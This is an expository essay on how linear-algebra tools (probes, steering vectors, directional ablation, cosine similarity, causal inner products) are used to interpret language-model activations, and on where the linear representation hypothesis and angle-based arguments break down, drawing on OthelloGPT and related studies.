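# Geometric intuitions from linear algebra in AI alignment arguments, and where they break

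## Activations as vectors, and the claim that concepts are directions

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers and computes its output from those lists. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, want to know what the numbers mean, since the text a model prints may not show why the model printed it. One popular approach treats each list as a point in a space of many dimensions, and a concept such as "French" or "false statement" as a direction in that space. Short formulas from linear algebra can then measure how much of the concept is present, add more of it, or remove it.

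People learn the intuitions behind these formulas on fully linear systems in two or three dimensions, but a language model works in thousands of dimensions and is linear only in parts. How far the intuitions carry over depends on the formula and on what a researcher concludes from it.

### How text becomes a vector

A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, is usually a transformer. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and its dimension, d, is the length of the list. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. After the last block, the model compares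 the final vector with a second table, called the unembedding, to score every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

A vector called the residual stream connects the blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, computes something, and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and every earlier layer's output. An activation is the value of that sum at one layer and one token position.

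Researchers use linear algebra here largely because sums are easy to take apart and add to. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) often works with only 64 or 128. Different layers can therefore exchange information through different subspaces without interfering with each other. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer adds its negative.

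Reading and writing are linear, but the computation between them is not. An MLP, for instance, passes its numbers through a function that may set negative values to zero. Even reading is linear only up to a scale factor that varies between inputs, because the model normalises the vector first.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream should also have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions rather than meaningful coordinates. In trained models, however, some coordinates do stand out. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* investigates why, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by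 coordinate.

A layer's activation is harder to define in some newer architectures. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4-Flash models have four parallel residual streams with learned mappings between them, as Sebastian Raschka describes. To get a single vector for "the activation at layer 20" in such a model, a researcher has to pick one stream or join all four.

### Four operations on an activation

A two-dimensional example is enough to define the terms. Suppose the activation is h = (4, 3) and the direction of some concept is v = (0.6, 0.8).

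The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so for v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (4, 3), v·h = 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself. The length of h is 5, and the length of v is 1, which makes v a unit vector. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 4.8 / 5 = 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Vectors at a right angle, such as v and u = (0.8, −0.6), are called orthogonal. The projection of h onto v is the part of h that lies along v, which is (v·h)v = (2.88, 3.84). A linear subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat region through the origin. The multiples of v form a line, which is a one-dimensional subspace.

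Reading a concept means computing the dot product w·h of a weight vector w and the activation vector h, often with a constant added. A linear probe is a w that a researcher has trained on labelled examples to give a high score when a property is present and a low score when it is absent. The model's last step also uses a dot product to score each candidate token. Proposed lie detectors use the same operation. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), Marks and Tegmark found a "truth direction" along which a simple probe separates true statements from false ones across many topics. The safety claim is that such a probe would also detect when a model asserts something it internally represents as false.

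To strengthen a concept, researchers replace h with h + αv, where α sets how much of v to add. With α = 2, the example becomes (5.2, 4.6). The reading along v rises from 4.8 to 6.8, and the reading along the orthogonal direction u stays at 1.4. A vector used this way is called a steering vector. Researchers often compute one by averaging the activations on examples with a property and subtracting the average on examples without it, which gives a difference-in-means vector. The corresponding safety claim is that a developer can make a running model more honest, or less inclined to flatter, without retraining it.

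Removing a concept, usually called directional ablation, subtracts the projection onto v, giving h − (v·h)v for unit v. In the example this leaves (1.12, −0.84), whose reading along v is zero. The hope is that a developer who finds the direction of a harmful trait can delete the trait without changing anything else. But the subtraction preserves readings only along directions orthogonal to v. If a second concept lies along (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.6 with v, its reading drops from 4 to 1.12. Such overlap is normal in trained networks, where vectors for apparently independent features are generally not orthogonal, according to Bau Lab's teaching page *Geometry of Distributed Representations*.

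The last operation compares two directions by their cosine. If the vectors that researchers extract from several misbehaving models all point nearly the same way, the models may share one fault that a single fix would correct, but the similarity alone does not prove this.

This arithmetic holds for any vectors, including random ones. It is an empirical claim that 4.8 is related to truth. It is also an empirical claim that steering will have the intended effect, because the altered vector still has to pass through the remaining nonlinear layers. Lengths and angles also depend on the choice of inner product, the rule for measuring them, and the ordinary dot product is only one option.

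### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts are directions grew out of word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2013 that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near the vector for "queen", as though the same gender direction led from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen". Later tests with other word vectors and a larger set of analogies gave much weaker results.

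The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" is older than the machine-learning idea it now names. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1976 cognitive science paper about people placing numerical samples along a mental number line. The survey found five papers that used the phrase through 2022, and 447 new ones in 2025.

They credit the surge to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who gave the hypothesis a formula. A feature is a property of the input that the network may represent, and each feature i has a direction Wᵢ. When features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is

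h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

An activation for a French legal document would then contain some amount of the "French" direction plus some of the "legal" direction. The model can use any amount of nonlinear computation to work out that a text is French, and only the last step, from the features to the activation, has to be linear. The formula also allows more than d features, because nearly orthogonal directions can share the space (superposition).

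"Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al., 2022) gives three reasons to expect networks to represent concepts as directions. First, a neuron responds more strongly the better its input matches its weights, so a layer naturally produces graded amounts along a direction. Second, a neuron in the next layer can pick up a linearly stored feature in one step, while a nonlinearly stored one would take several. Third, separate directions may let a network generalise to combinations of features that were rare in training. These seem like good reasons why linear storage would be convenient, but they do not show that training always produces it. The paper acknowledges that a network with several layers can store information nonlinearly and recover it, and describes its expectation that this is inefficient as an intuition.

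A plain sum of directions also omits how the concepts relate. The sum of the directions for "dog", "man" and "bites" is the same whether the dog bites the man or the man bites the dog. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) raises this sort of concern about what it calls the "bag of features" model, observing that most computer programs need data structures much richer than sets.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the original definition confused two claims. One is that each feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah considers linear behaviour much the deeper property. A feature could spread over several dimensions and still behave linearly.

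Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished two forms of the hypothesis by how much of a network they cover. The weak form holds that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, while the strong form holds that all or the vast majority are. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought the weak form was well supported and the strong form was probably false.

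Safety arguments depend on different forms of the claim. A lie detector requires only that the model it is used on represent truth linearly, even if that model represents days of the week on a circle. A plan to list every feature in a model and check that none is dangerous requires something close to the strong form, because the list would miss any dangerous feature that is not a direction. Smith points out that *Toy Models of Superposition* itself describes such a plan.

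The weak form, on the other hand, is almost impossible to refute. If a feature turns out not to be a direction, a defender can reply that it was never one of the "some". Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name one feature, one model, one location inside the model and one set of inputs. That seems right, but it means that a result about sentiment in the middle layers of one model gives only modest support to a claim about deception in another.

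The strong and weak forms leave open what it means for even one concept to be "linear". Victor Veitch, a statistician, called the hypothesis a piece of widely believed folk wisdom in a talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* (2023), and told the audience of having quickly given up on whether it was true in order to work out what it meant. The resulting paper, by Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separates three meanings:

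- Subspace: the differences "woman" − "man", "queen" − "king" and so on all lie along one line.
- Measurement: a linear probe can recover the concept, for example the probability that the next word will be French.
- Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept, say from English to French, and leaves other concepts as they were.

Park and colleagues prove how a concept's direction relates to measuring the concept and to changing it. The proofs use two different spaces, one for the vectors of output words and one for the vectors of contexts (the text so far). If the word pairs for a concept share a direction, that direction gives a linear measurement of the concept. If matched pairs of contexts share a direction ("He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England"), adding it to a context's vector shifts the target concept without shifting concepts that can vary independently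 of it. The vectors for measuring and changing a concept therefore need not be the same list of numbers, though they coincide under an inner product that the paper constructs. So a researcher who has found a good truth probe has not necessarily found a vector that makes the model truthful. The proofs also apply only to the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, while in most experiments probing and steering work best in the middle of the network.

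*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations count as the same. This matters because the four operations don't all respond to a change of representation in the same way. If we stretch the activation space along one axis and adjust the later weights to compensate, the model behaves as before. A suitably adjusted probe reads every concept just as well, but the cosines between directions change.

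### Decodable information and information the model uses

A successful probe shows that a dot product can extract information from the activations, but it doesn't show that the rest of the network uses that information. Lee and colleagues call these two claims representation formation and representation use, and find that the literature often conflates them. They define a feature as linearly represented if some linear map predicts it from the activations with an error below a stated tolerance. They say the model uses the feature if, in addition, a specified change to the representation produces the matching change in the output.

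Neither a successful probe nor successful steering proves that a model normally relies on the vector in question. Suppose an activation has three coordinates. On ordinary text, the first and second are both 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, while the third is always 0. The later layers compute their answer from the sum of the first and third coordinates and ignore the second. A probe on the second coordinate then separates true from false perfectly, but erasing that coordinate doesn't change the answer. Adding to the third coordinate does change the answer, even though that coordinate carries no information on ordinary text.

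Correlations in the data create the same gap in less artificial settings. Park and colleagues give the example of a corpus in which French text is disproportionately about men. A probe for gender could partly detect whether the text is French and still score well.

Testing whether a model uses information encoded in its activations requires intervening on them. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), researchers altered what a model's activations encoded about relative clauses, such as "that the dog chased", and measured the effect on its predictions of grammatical agreement. Earlier work had erased a distinction from the activations and examined how the model's word predictions changed.

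How much the difference matters depends on the task. A lie detector could use the unused second coordinate for as long as that coordinate matched the first, but an attempt to remove a trait by erasing an unused coordinate would fail from the start.

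## Evidence that concepts are stored along lines

Some of the strongest evidence for linear representations comes from a model that plays the board game Othello, because researchers can compute the true state of the board and check a probe against it. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc flips every opposing disc in an unbroken line between it and another disc of its own colour, so one move can change squares far away.

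Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small transformer called OthelloGPT to predict legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it a board or the rules. They then used probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about 20% of the time, while two-layer neural network probes were wrong less than 2% of the time. When the researchers edited the activations until the nonlinear probe read a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to fit that board. The model therefore seemed to store and use a concept that did not lie along a line.

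Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation of disc ownership in OthelloGPT by redefining ownership relative to the player about to move. The model predicts moves for both players, so they trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to that player ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

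| Probe | States it distinguishes | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on an untrained model | black, white, empty | 34–37% |
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62–75% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 63–99% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 91–99.6% |

Algebra shows why the second and fourth rows differ so much. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is "mine" when c and t match, so the mine/yours feature is m = c × t. Suppose the model stores m along some direction. On black's turn, a positive reading means a black disc, and one move later it means a white disc. A linear probe for colour can't account for this change because it uses the same weights on every turn. Giving the probe t as well doesn't help, because no weighted sum of m and t equals their product, which is c. A two-layer probe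 can compute the product, and Nanda suspects in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the original nonlinear probe did so.

The new probe vectors also worked for editing the model's representation of the board. To turn an opponent's disc into one's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" vector for that square to the residual stream at each layer. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 test cases, the model averaged 0.10 errors with the edit and 2.72 without it. The earlier, more complicated method of editing through the nonlinear probe averaged 0.12.

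Researchers have found similar results in other models. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites follow-up work that found linear board representations even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

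Treating the directions as separate, however, misses structure they share. Ordinary linear probes find 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that instead learns one vector per square, one vector per state and a rule for combining the two. It reads the board with 99% accuracy using about 57,000 parameters, compared with 98,000 for the separate linear probes. They could also derive almost exactly the same 192 directions from a larger version of this probe, so those directions may be by-products of a more structured representation.

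### Comparing probe scores with a baseline

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) provides a baseline for judging the 75% score for black versus white. A classifier that was given only which player had placed each disc and how long ago, and never worked out a flip, still got 80% of squares right. Garg's own linear probe for black and white scored 74%, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model stores the effect of flips in that form. For mine and yours, the baseline was 81% and the linear probe reached 99%, which closes about 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

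Garg applied the same check to the well-known finding by Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) that linear probes can read the coordinates of named places from the activations of Llama 2. Spelling alone carries some of that information, since "Iowa's Dallas County" includes the name of the state. A classifier that saw only short letter sequences explained 61% of the variance in the location of places around the world. The probe on the largest Llama 2 model explained 91%, or 77% of what spelling left unexplained. For places within New York City, spelling explained 33%, while the probes explained 22% for the smallest model and 36% for the largest. After accounting for spelling, there is still evidence for a linear map of the world, but little for a linear map of the city.

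### Analogies, facts and categories

The older evidence from word vectors depends heavily on the test. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", researchers compute b − a + c and pick the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. According to the survey by Lee and colleagues, GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, answered 75% of analogies correctly on one such test. On a larger benchmark called BATS, its accuracy fell below 30%. Since the arithmetic was the same, the drop suggests that some relations between words are roughly constant shifts and many others are not.

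Research on modern language models has begun to explain which relations are linear. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies factual relations such as that between a musician and an instrument. Let s be the activation for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and o the final activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". The relation counts as linear if the same matrix W and vector b give o ≈ Ws + b for nearly every musician. This is a looser condition than requiring a single direction to represent the relation, because adding a direction shifts every activation by the same amount, while a matrix can also stretch and rotate.

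They estimated W and b from eight examples per relation, then used them to edit the subject's activation to make the model give a different answer, such as "guitar". A relation's causality score is the share of these edits that work. Across relations, the score correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training data, compared with 0.66 for how often the subject appeared and 0.59 for the object.

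In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, relations whose pairs appeared together more than about 1,000 times had an average causality score above 0.9. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It didn't matter how far training had progressed. Common relations were often already linear after 41 billion of the roughly 2 trillion training tokens.

A model can recall a rare relation accurately without representing it linearly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although stars and their constellations appeared together in its training data only about 21 times on average. Edits based on a linear map worked only 44% of the time, so the model evidently retrieves many of these facts in a way that a single linear map doesn't capture.

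Merullo and colleagues did not alter the training data, so frequency may not be the cause, and they say that linear representations of common concepts might just be easier to find. They also studied only factual relations, which are easy to count, so their thresholds do not show whether a trait such as deceptiveness will be represented linearly.

Categories are a harder case because they nest. For example, Osaka is in Japan, Japan is in Eastern Asia, and Eastern Asia is in Asia. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate linear map for each level of these hierarchies in five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They kept only facts that the model answered correctly, and tested the maps on branches left out of training. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas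 and Oceania, and tested on Asia and Africa.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the method picked the correct parent category 52% of the time for research topics and 93% for organisations. Averaging the activations of each category's members was correct between 29% and 47% of the time. Editing was less reliable. In one comparison across models, the method picked the correct parent category for 80% of organisms in Qwen3 14B, but edits changed the model's answer as intended only 12% of the time.

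In this result, "linear" also refers to a subspace of 150 to 250 dimensions, out of several thousand. The hierarchies had a similar shape in each domain but occupied largely different subspaces, so a researcher who had found the subspace for places could not assume that it would also work for animals.

### Why training might favour lines

One explanation starts from the way a language model chooses its next word. Let h be the final activation and u(y) the unembedding vector for a token y. The model takes the dot product h·u(y) for every token and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities:

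P(y) = exp(h·u(y)) / (the sum of exp(h·u) over all tokens)

Dividing the probability of "queen" by the probability of "king" cancels the sum. Taking the logarithm then leaves

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(u(queen) − u(king))

The relative odds of any two words therefore depend on a single dot product. If it equals 2 for "queen" versus "king", the model gives "queen" about 7.4 times the probability of "king". This relationship follows from the architecture and holds even for an untrained model. But it doesn't guarantee a gender direction, because the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" could be entirely unlike the difference between those for "queen" and "king".

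Training could make the two differences similar. Suppose the odds of "queen" against "king" equalled the odds of "woman" against "man" in every context. A model that learned these odds would have h·(u(queen) − u(king)) = h·(u(woman) − u(man)) for every activation h. If the activations span the whole space, the two differences must be the same vector. In real text, the odds match only loosely. For example, "The most powerful piece in chess is the" favours "queen" over "king" for reasons unrelated to gender.

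According to Merullo and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues proved in 2024 that a condition of matched odds encourages linear representations. They also proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, tends towards linear representations when the condition fails. Park and colleagues start from the same softmax formula in their proofs about measuring and changing a concept.

The other explanation is that linearly stored features are easy to retrieve. *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that a later neuron can pick them up in one step. For example, Nanda found that one neuron in OthelloGPT seems to respond when square C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds one of the player's own. The three squares lie on a diagonal, so this pattern makes C0 a legal move. The neuron needs to detect only this pattern if it reads mine/yours features, but with black/white features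 it would have to detect one pattern on black's turn and the same pattern with the colors swapped on white's. This may be why the model has a line for "mine" and none for "black", though Lee and colleagues consider the general idea that networks prefer easily retrieved features largely speculative.

### Last-layer theory and middle-layer evidence

The softmax argument doesn't hold for the middle layers of the network. An activation h at a middle layer passes through the remaining layers before the softmax, so the log-odds become g(h)·(u(queen) − u(king)), where g is the function those layers compute. Since g is nonlinear, the derivation doesn't require the model to store gender along a line in h.

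The theory applies to the last layer, but the survey by Lee and colleagues found that experiments give the clearest linear results in middle layers. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested traits including sycophancy, refusal and truthfulness in a 28-layer model, and found that probing and steering worked best at layer 15. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for place and time stopped improving about halfway through the network. The nonlinear representations in the survey, such as numbers arranged on a spiral, came most often from the last layer.

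Ease of retrieval fits this pattern better than the softmax argument does. A middle layer's results are useful only if later layers can read them, whereas the last layer only has to rank the possible next tokens. A model might therefore keep a general property such as sentiment easy to read in its middle layers and lose it once the next word is settled. This explanation is a plausible guess, and Lee and colleagues list the mismatch as an open problem. Until it is resolved, a researcher who steers a model at layer 15 can't cite the last-layer proofs as the reason steering should work.

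### What could count against the hypothesis

Lee and colleagues respond to this variation by turning their rule for testable claims into a formula. Once a researcher has fixed the model, the location, the feature f and the distribution D of inputs, the model has formed a linear representation of f if there are a matrix W and a vector b such that

the average over inputs x from D of loss(W h(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε

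Here h(x) is the activation at the chosen location, f(x) is the correct label, and ε is the error that the researcher will tolerate.

In a later layer of OthelloGPT, for example, with random legal games and a tolerance of 1%, labeling squares as mine/yours/empty satisfies the definition, but labeling them as black/white/empty does not. The editing experiment supports the separate claim that the model uses the mine/yours representation.

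The definition lacks a baseline. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a Llama 2 chat model, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. All four attributes would meet the definition at a tolerance of 6%. But Garg found that a classifier using only the wording of the conversations scored 92% to 98%. GPT-3.5 and the Llama 2 chat model had written the conversations while playing users with those attributes, so the wording revealed them. A feature can therefore satisfy the definition even when the probe's success shows little about what the model has inferred.

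The weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are directions, needs only one good example to be true, and OthelloGPT provides one. But its truth implies nothing about whether any other feature is a direction. Researchers often use the hypothesis as a reason to expect that whatever feature they are looking for will be linear. The survey's most serious criticism, that the weak form can hardly be falsified, has more force against this use than against the literal claim.

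The Othello work tested a risky prediction of the linear representation hypothesis. Nanda reports that Chris Olah predicted in advance that the nonlinear probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original study, expected a truly nonlinear one. Researchers did switch to another feature after black/white failed, which could look like an evasion, but the new feature was simple and had to pass the editing test as well as the probing test.

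Still, if mine/yours had failed too, a defender could have proposed a third feature, then a fourth. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this flexibility. A neuron that stores the square of a distance represents the distance nonlinearly, but it is a linear representation of the squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity.

The charge seems right about open-ended searches for a feature that fits, but the survey's remedy of testing one named feature at a time is stricter than necessary. The results from Merullo and colleagues suggest that in OLMo-7B, factual relations whose pairs appear together more than 1,000 times should have an average causality score above 0.9. This claim is general but still falsifiable, because a new batch of common relations with low scores would refute it, provided that researchers chose the relations before measuring them. They would have to find the threshold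 again for each model, because OLMo-1B needed about four times as many co-occurrences as OLMo-7B.

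## What angles and orthogonality mean inside a network

Much of the evidence for linear representations doesn't depend on angles. For example, a probe's accuracy on one Othello square doesn't depend on the angle between its weights and the weights for another square. But researchers also often take a cosine near 0 between two concepts' directions as a sign that the concepts are independent, and a cosine near 1 as a sign that they are the same.

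A vector space comes with two operations, adding vectors and multiplying them by numbers. These are enough to define lines, planes and weighted sums, but lengths and angles also require an inner product. The ordinary dot product is one, and every other has the form ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that makes ⟨u, u⟩ positive for every nonzero u. Angles depend on the choice of M, and changing units while keeping the dot product has the same effect as changing M. If we list people's heights and weights, for example, the angle between two people's vectors changes when we switch from centimetres to metres. The coordinates of an activation have no natural units either.

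### How probes and steering vectors respond to a change of coordinates

Suppose we redescribe every activation h as Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. Steering with v turns h into h + v, and A(h + v) = Ah + Av, so the steering vector becomes Av. A probe w must still give the same reading, so its new version w′ must satisfy w′·(Ah) = w·h for every h. This gives w′ = A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse.

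The matrix A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] turns (x, y) into (x + y, y). Suppose the original coordinates, x and y, are two features.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (4, 3) | (7, 3) |
| Steering vector, feature 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Steering vector, feature 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Probe, feature 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Probe, feature 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The steering vectors were orthogonal and are now 45 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.71. The cosine between the probes is now −0.71. The probes still give 4 and 3 for the activation, and adding (1, 1) still raises feature 2 by 1 and leaves feature 1 unchanged, because (1, −1)·(1, 1) = 0. The change preserves the dot product between a probe and a steering vector, but not the angle between two probes or two steering vectors.

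Problems arise when a researcher uses a probe as a steering vector, or a steering vector as a probe. Before the change, the two vectors for feature 1 were the same list of numbers. Afterwards, steering with the probe (1, −1) would raise feature 1 by 2 and lower feature 2 by 1. Directional ablation also fails, because projecting (1, 0) out of (7, 3) leaves (0, 3), where feature 1 has the value −3 instead of 0.

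Yao, Li and Liu prove in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that no rule for converting probes into steering vectors respects every change of coordinates, except the useless rule that always returns zero. Choosing an inner product gives a rule, but it respects only the changes that preserve that inner product. They find that researchers routinely skip this choice because a computer stores both probes and steering vectors as d numbers. Researchers then compare the two by cosine or steer with the probe weights themselves.

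### Which quantities survive

Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the largest family of coordinate changes that leaves each one the same. Each quantity in this table also stays the same under the changes in the rows below it.

| Change of coordinates | Quantities that survive |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a shift | Rank (how many independent directions the activations span); whether one subspace contains or meets another |
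| Rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, plus a shift | Cosine between directions, orthogonality, leading principal components, nearest neighbours |
| Rotation and reflection, plus a shift | Distance between activations, length of a steering vector |

Linearity is fairly robust. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 2024 theorem about models that have the same output probabilities. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all of these models or in none, but there is no such guarantee for angles.

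The weights can compensate for different coordinate changes in different parts of the network. In the residual stream, they can compensate for a rotation but not for a shear like A, because the model usually divides each vector by something close to its ordinary length, which a rotation preserves and a shear distorts. The architecture therefore gives some reason to use the ordinary dot product in the residual stream, but it doesn't follow that a cosine there measures how concepts are related.

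Inside an attention head, the angles between vectors can change without affecting the model's output. The head computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector k for each token it can attend to, and the dot product q·k determines how much attention each one gets. Suppose two keys are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. If we triple the first coordinate of every key and divide the first coordinate of every query by three, every dot product q·k stays the same, and so does the model's output. But the keys are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.8.

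Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's position. This restricts the allowed changes to rotating and rescaling each pair separately. The cosine between keys can still change, because the example works when its two coordinates belong to different pairs.

This freedom affects KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Yao and colleagues point out that KeyDiff could discard different tokens under two sets of weights that compute exactly the same function. They suggest measuring the average squared change in q·k from swapping one key for another, which is the same for both sets of weights. They don't dispute that KeyDiff works in practice, but they do dispute that key angles explain why.

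Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model. But they argue that an angle which differs between equivalent sets of weights is a fact only about one set of weights and the training run that produced it. To claim anything more general, a researcher has to show that the angle is stable across random seeds and training runs, which they say rarely happens. This distinction seems fair. A developer monitoring one deployed model can use its cosines as they are, but a claim that two traits are independent in language models in general needs more evidence than one model's cosine.

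### The causal inner product

The final layer leaves the most freedom in choosing an inner product. Park and colleagues observe that, for any invertible matrix A and vector β, replacing each token y's unembedding vector γ(y) with Aγ(y) + β and the final activation λ with A⁻ᵀλ leaves every output probability unchanged. The matrices cancel in the dot product λ·γ(y), and the shift β adds the same amount to every token's score, which doesn't affect the softmax. The training objective depends only on those probabilities, so it doesn't single out an inner product.

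"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" uses an inner product, called a causal inner product, that makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and English-versus-French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not.

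Measuring enough concepts to find such an inner product directly would be impractical, so Park and colleagues derive it from the vocabulary. Suppose there are d mutually separable concepts whose directions form a basis. Scale each direction to length 1 under the unknown matrix M and make them the columns of a matrix G. Because the directions are orthogonal under M,

GᵀMG = I, and so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.

Next, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Learning that a word is French, for instance, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The inner product turns a direction g into the probe Mg, so the assumption means that GᵀMΣMG is diagonal, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Substituting for M gives

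Σ = GD⁻¹Gᵀ

for some diagonal matrix D with positive entries. If D is the identity, then Σ = GGᵀ = M⁻¹, and the causal inner product is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing D, so the derivation narrows the options without leaving exactly one.

The causal inner product gives less weight to directions in which the unembedding vectors vary a lot. Suppose these vectors have variance 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation. The directions (2, 1) and (2, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.6, but their causal inner product is 4/4 − 1/1 = 0. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal in the ordinary sense. Rescaling a space so that every direction has variance 1 is called whitening.

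Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, including verb tense, gender, capitalisation and translation between languages. They estimated each concept's direction by averaging the differences between the unembedding vectors of word pairs. Most concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, and those that overlapped tended to be related, such as the verb concepts. Converting probes into steering vectors also worked. Adding the converted gender vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. In similar contexts, it raised the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "King" against "king".

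Unexpectedly, the ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal in Llama 2. One clear exception was word frequency ("bad" versus "terrible"), whose direction overlapped with those of many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, however, the causal inner product still captured the relations between concepts, but the ordinary dot product did not.

### Would anything look orthogonal after whitening?

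Park and co-workers then extended the approach to hierarchies. They predicted that the vector for "mammal" would equal the vector for "animal" plus a vector orthogonal to it, and they reported this pattern in Gemma-2B.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that the same method finds the same geometry even where there is no meaningful structure. They ran the original code on emotion words and found joy words centred near zero on the sadness axis, although they expected opposites to have negative values. They then made up five categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated things such as toasters, penguins and submarines, and got similar plots. They also found the pattern in a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

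Their explanation starts with whitening, which could make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal if a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens. Suppose there were six tokens, a to f, and we called the first three "bleggs" and the rest "rubes", then divided the bleggs into further types. Every predicted relation would hold for these meaningless categories. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all its token vectors exactly orthogonal. But random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. The cosine between two random unit vectors has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.022 for d = 2,048. We should therefore expect a near-zero cosine between two concepts by default.

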